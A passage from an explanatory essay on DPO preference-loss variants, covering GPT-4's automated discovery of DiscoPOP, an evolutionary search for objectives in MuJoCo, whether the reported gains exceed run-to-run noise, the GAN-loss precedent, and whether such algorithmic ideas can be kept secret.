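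These estimates leave out salaries, failed experiments and work that others had already paid for. Meta, Mistral and Google had trained the base models, and proprietary models supplied much of the preference data and nearly all of the judging. Inventing a loss was cheap partly because large companies offered the expensive parts free or for a few cents per call.

### DiscoPOP: losses written by a language model

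In June 2024, Lu and colleagues automated the invention itself. They told GPT-4 to act as a machine learning researcher and showed it the code of four published losses (DPO, the hinge loss, IPO and a pairwise version of KTO) with their MT-Bench scores. The search then repeated four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes down an idea, a name and the Python code for a new loss.
2. A test checks that the code runs. If it doesn't, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again.
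3. The loss replaces DPO in the last stage of training a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, with all other settings unchanged.
4. The trained model answers the MT-Bench questions, and GPT-4 receives the score before it proposes the next loss.

The team evaluated about 100 losses this way. Training took about 400 GPU-hours at 4 GPU-hours per loss, or $800 at the price assumed above. The 16,000 MT-Bench grades would add $320 at 2 cents each.

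GPT-4 mostly recombined familiar parts. One of the seven losses highlighted in the paper is the plain average of DPO's logistic loss and the exponential loss, which Tang and colleagues had already listed in February. Another, PADLL, multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9 and halves it for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. In a warm-up experiment on image classification, GPT-4 also started with label smoothing, then tried a squared error, and then combined the two.

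The team gave the name DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization) to a loss that blends the logistic and exponential functions. With z for β times the log-ratio gap h, it is

f(z) = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + s · e^(−z), with s = σ(z/0.05)

The weight s is close to 0 when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order and close to 1 when it clearly ranks the pair in the right order. The loss has a hump near zero because the switch between the two functions is abrupt and the exponential function is the higher of the two. The table shows this at β = 0.05, the value used throughout the search.

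| Log-ratio gap h | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.4 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 3 (the example pair) | 0.621 | 0.849 |
| 5 | 0.576 | 0.777 |

At the start of training, a small step that reduces the DiscoPOP loss makes the rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one, moving the pair toward a local minimum at a gap of about −2.4. The example pair has improved by DPO's measure, but its DiscoPOP loss is slightly higher than when training began. If updates from other pairs carry a pair past the local maximum, reducing the loss then widens its gap as usual, but pairs that don't get past it can stay at the local minimum.

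Tang and colleagues had required a preference loss to slope downward at zero, so a person deriving a loss by hand would probably have rejected DiscoPOP's shape. Lu and colleagues noticed the unusual gradient and suggested that it might help by introducing randomness or a kind of curriculum. In their training logs, DiscoPOP ranked preference pairs less accurately than the three other losses shown.

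### How good the discovered losses were

DiscoPOP's benchmark scores are close to DPO's. In the table, the AlpacaEval 2 column gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4, and the last column gives them against human-written summaries of Reddit posts. DBAQL and AQFL are two of the other discovered losses.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by the team | 7.888 | 12.8% | 82.8% |
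| DPO, Hugging Face's released model | 7.810 | 14.7% | not tested |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.8% | 81.9% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.9% | 76.1% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.6% | 76.2% |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.4% | 78.7% |

On MT-Bench, DiscoPOP scores 0.028 points higher than the team's own DPO model. The two DPO models, which share a recipe, are 0.078 apart. If that gap reflects ordinary variation between runs, the standard deviation of a score is about 0.055, and the best of 20 losses exactly as good as DPO would score about 0.10 above the average. DBAQL, the highest scorer out of about 100 candidates, leads DPO by 0.090. A standard deviation based on two models is very uncertain, but the search could plausibly have produced these scores by luck. DBAQL did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which also suggests that its MT-Bench lead may have been luck.

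The DiscoPOP paper's main claim is based on the AlpacaEval 2 win rate without length control, which rose from 11.2% with DPO to 13.2% with DiscoPOP, a gain of about 1.4 standard errors. With length control, DiscoPOP matches the DPO model that Hugging Face had released. The team picked DiscoPOP from its seven finalists partly because it did well on these additional tests, so the tests were no longer an independent check.

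On film reviews, DiscoPOP reached somewhat higher rewards than DPO at moderate values of β, but it failed to converge when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews instead of learning to write positive ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the trough. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and training collapsed. The search gave GPT-4 results only for β = 0.05, so it did not penalize losses that work only near that value.

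DiscoPOP is now one of the 15 options in TRL. Hugging Face writes there that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on all three tasks, but DPO did slightly better on three of the four measures for the summarization task. The experiment is good evidence that a language model could write new, working preference losses in mid-2024, but only weak evidence that any of them improved on DPO.

### Searching for objectives with evolution

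GPT-4 needed only about 100 attempts because its training had already covered the literature. A search without that knowledge needs many more. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues called tests on language models prohibitively expensive and noisy, so in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) they moved the search to MuJoCo, a simulator in which virtual robots learn to move. The true reward is known there, and training an agent takes little compute.

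They began with a family of losses that contains DPO and ORPO. In the one-stage version, training maximizes

E[ ψ(π(y_w)) + λ g( φ⁻¹(π(y_w)) − φ⁻¹(π(y_l)) ) ]

where ψ, g and φ⁻¹ are increasing functions, and y_w and y_l are now sequences of movements. The first term plays the part of SFT and the second compares the pair. With ψ(p) = log p, g(z) = log σ(z) and φ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), this is ORPO without length normalization. A two-stage version with a reference model gives DPO when φ⁻¹ is the logarithm.

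Small neural networks represent the three functions, and an evolution strategy adjusts them. In each step, the program draws 128 random changes to the networks' parameters and tries both adding and subtracting each one, which gives 256 objectives. It trains an agent with each objective and measures the agent's average reward over 100 attempts. If adding a change worked better than subtracting it, the parameters move in that direction.

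Doing this with language models would take many steps, each requiring 256 × 4 = 1,024 GPU-hours even with runs as short as those in the DiscoPOP search, or 8,192 GPU-hours with runs like Zephyr's.

The search found objectives that clearly beat the eight existing ones in the simulator, on both noisy and mixed-quality data. Mainly, the new objectives kept widening the gap long after the chosen sequence had become more likely than the rejected one, which is nearly the opposite of IPO's fixed target. Alfano and colleagues used this observation to design TA-MPO, a loss for language models that shifts gradually from SFT to preference training. They report that it significantly improved on their baselines in one alignment task. The advantage in the simulator is better established because they could measure the true reward there.

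### What the number of variants is evidence of

If "entry" means publishing a working alternative to DPO, there is a strong case that the barrier was low. Three researchers could do it within months. The code was short, and a first experiment cost about as much as a textbook. Some losses overlapped without anyone noticing, which suggests that people were producing them faster than they could read one another's work. Different methods also shared abbreviations. MPO stands for Maximum Preference Optimization, Mirror Preference Optimization (by Alfano and colleagues), and Mixed Preference Optimization, the combination of three losses in the TRL manual.

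The low barrier to creating variants doesn't mean that DPO itself was easy to invent, since every variant came after the DPO paper and nearly all of them start from its formula. The teams also helped one another. Meng and colleagues thank DPO author Eric Mitchell for feedback, a KTO author for advice on training KTO models and a CPO author for checking their CPO runs. The 23 variants came from a community improving a shared design, so they are not all independent discoveries.

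The spring of 2023, when RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO all appeared, is closer to a case of independent discovery. Several groups were working on the problem at once, but only one arrived at DPO's loss. Lu and colleagues trace the formula for the optimal policy to work from 2008, and the RLHF objective for language models dates from 2019, so the main ideas had been public for about four years before anyone published the combination. But for most of that time, few people outside large companies had strong models to train, so the delay may reflect a lack of interest as much as the difficulty of the idea.

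In controlled comparisons, no variant reliably beat a well-tuned DPO. If "entry" means producing a real improvement, the variants give little reason to call the barrier low. They could even suggest that it was high, because dozens of attempts produced so few improvements that held up under testing.

The number of DPO variants partly reflects how academic credit works. A new, named loss that improves results by a few points is easier to publish than the finding that DPO works better with a different β, although the latter may be more useful. Researchers therefore have an incentive to propose new losses whether or not they are needed, and DPO's short formula makes this easy because several of its parts can be replaced.

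Other work remained expensive. Human preference data still required paid annotators, and only a few companies could test a loss on a model as large as the largest Llama 3. Evaluating each model took few resources, but it was a poor way to distinguish good losses from those that scored well by chance. Alfano and colleagues needed many reliable measurements, so they did most of their study without language models.

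### The precedent of GANs

Researchers had proposed a similar series of variants after the generative adversarial network (GAN) was introduced in 2014. A GAN learns to produce images by competing with a second network that is trained to tell its output from real images, and many of the variants changed the loss. In 2018, Lucic and colleagues compared several of the best-known losses with equal tuning budgets in *Are GANs Created Equal?* They found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and that none consistently outperformed the original.

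Li draws the parallel with DPO and suggests that the pattern may be common to families of modified losses. Two cases are too few to establish that, and Li's own experiment could have missed improvements of several points. But in both fields, the original loss was easy to edit, results varied between runs, and authors decided how much effort to put into tuning competing methods. Under those conditions, one would expect many papers to report improvements even if all the losses were equally good.

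The GAN study also appeared four years after the original method. The SimPO team published the first broad comparison of DPO variants with serious tuning only one year after DPO, although the team was promoting its own loss.

### Keeping such an idea secret

Different parts of this history support different conclusions about whether a company that found DPO first would have protected its lead by not publishing it.

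The Google memo *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*, which leaked in May 2023, a few weeks before the DPO paper, argued that secrets of this kind don't last. Researchers regularly move between companies and take their knowledge with them, it said, and outsiders with cheap hardware were already improving open models quickly. The DPO variants fit this view well. A one-line loss is easy to remember, and a company can't make it secret again once it is out. After DPO was published, outsiders explored most of the nearby alternatives within months. University researchers also found DPO without a leak, so a company that had kept it secret would have lost its advantage by May 2023.

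Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite position in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that stealing the leading laboratories' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to a rival as having a computing cluster ten times larger, and that the laboratories should guard them far more carefully. He had larger advances in mind than a preference loss, such as ways around the shortage of training data. But DPO's history also lends his view some support. The rapid follow-up work began only after DPO was published, so it doesn't show how soon outsiders would have found the idea themselves. If the first step is hard, keeping it secret also delays the easier steps that follow.

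The two views disagree less about the variants themselves. A company would have gained little by hiding IPO or SimPO, since a rival using well-tuned DPO would have done about as well. Data and settings would have been more valuable secrets, since outsiders needed months to find good ones even though the DPO formula and code were public. But Zephyr's published recipe ended that delay for everyone, so this knowledge loses its value quickly once one capable group shares it.

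All of this evidence comes from published ideas. If a laboratory has a better preference loss that no outsider has found, no count of variants includes it. Some such losses could therefore have stayed secret for years, even though the public work moved quickly.
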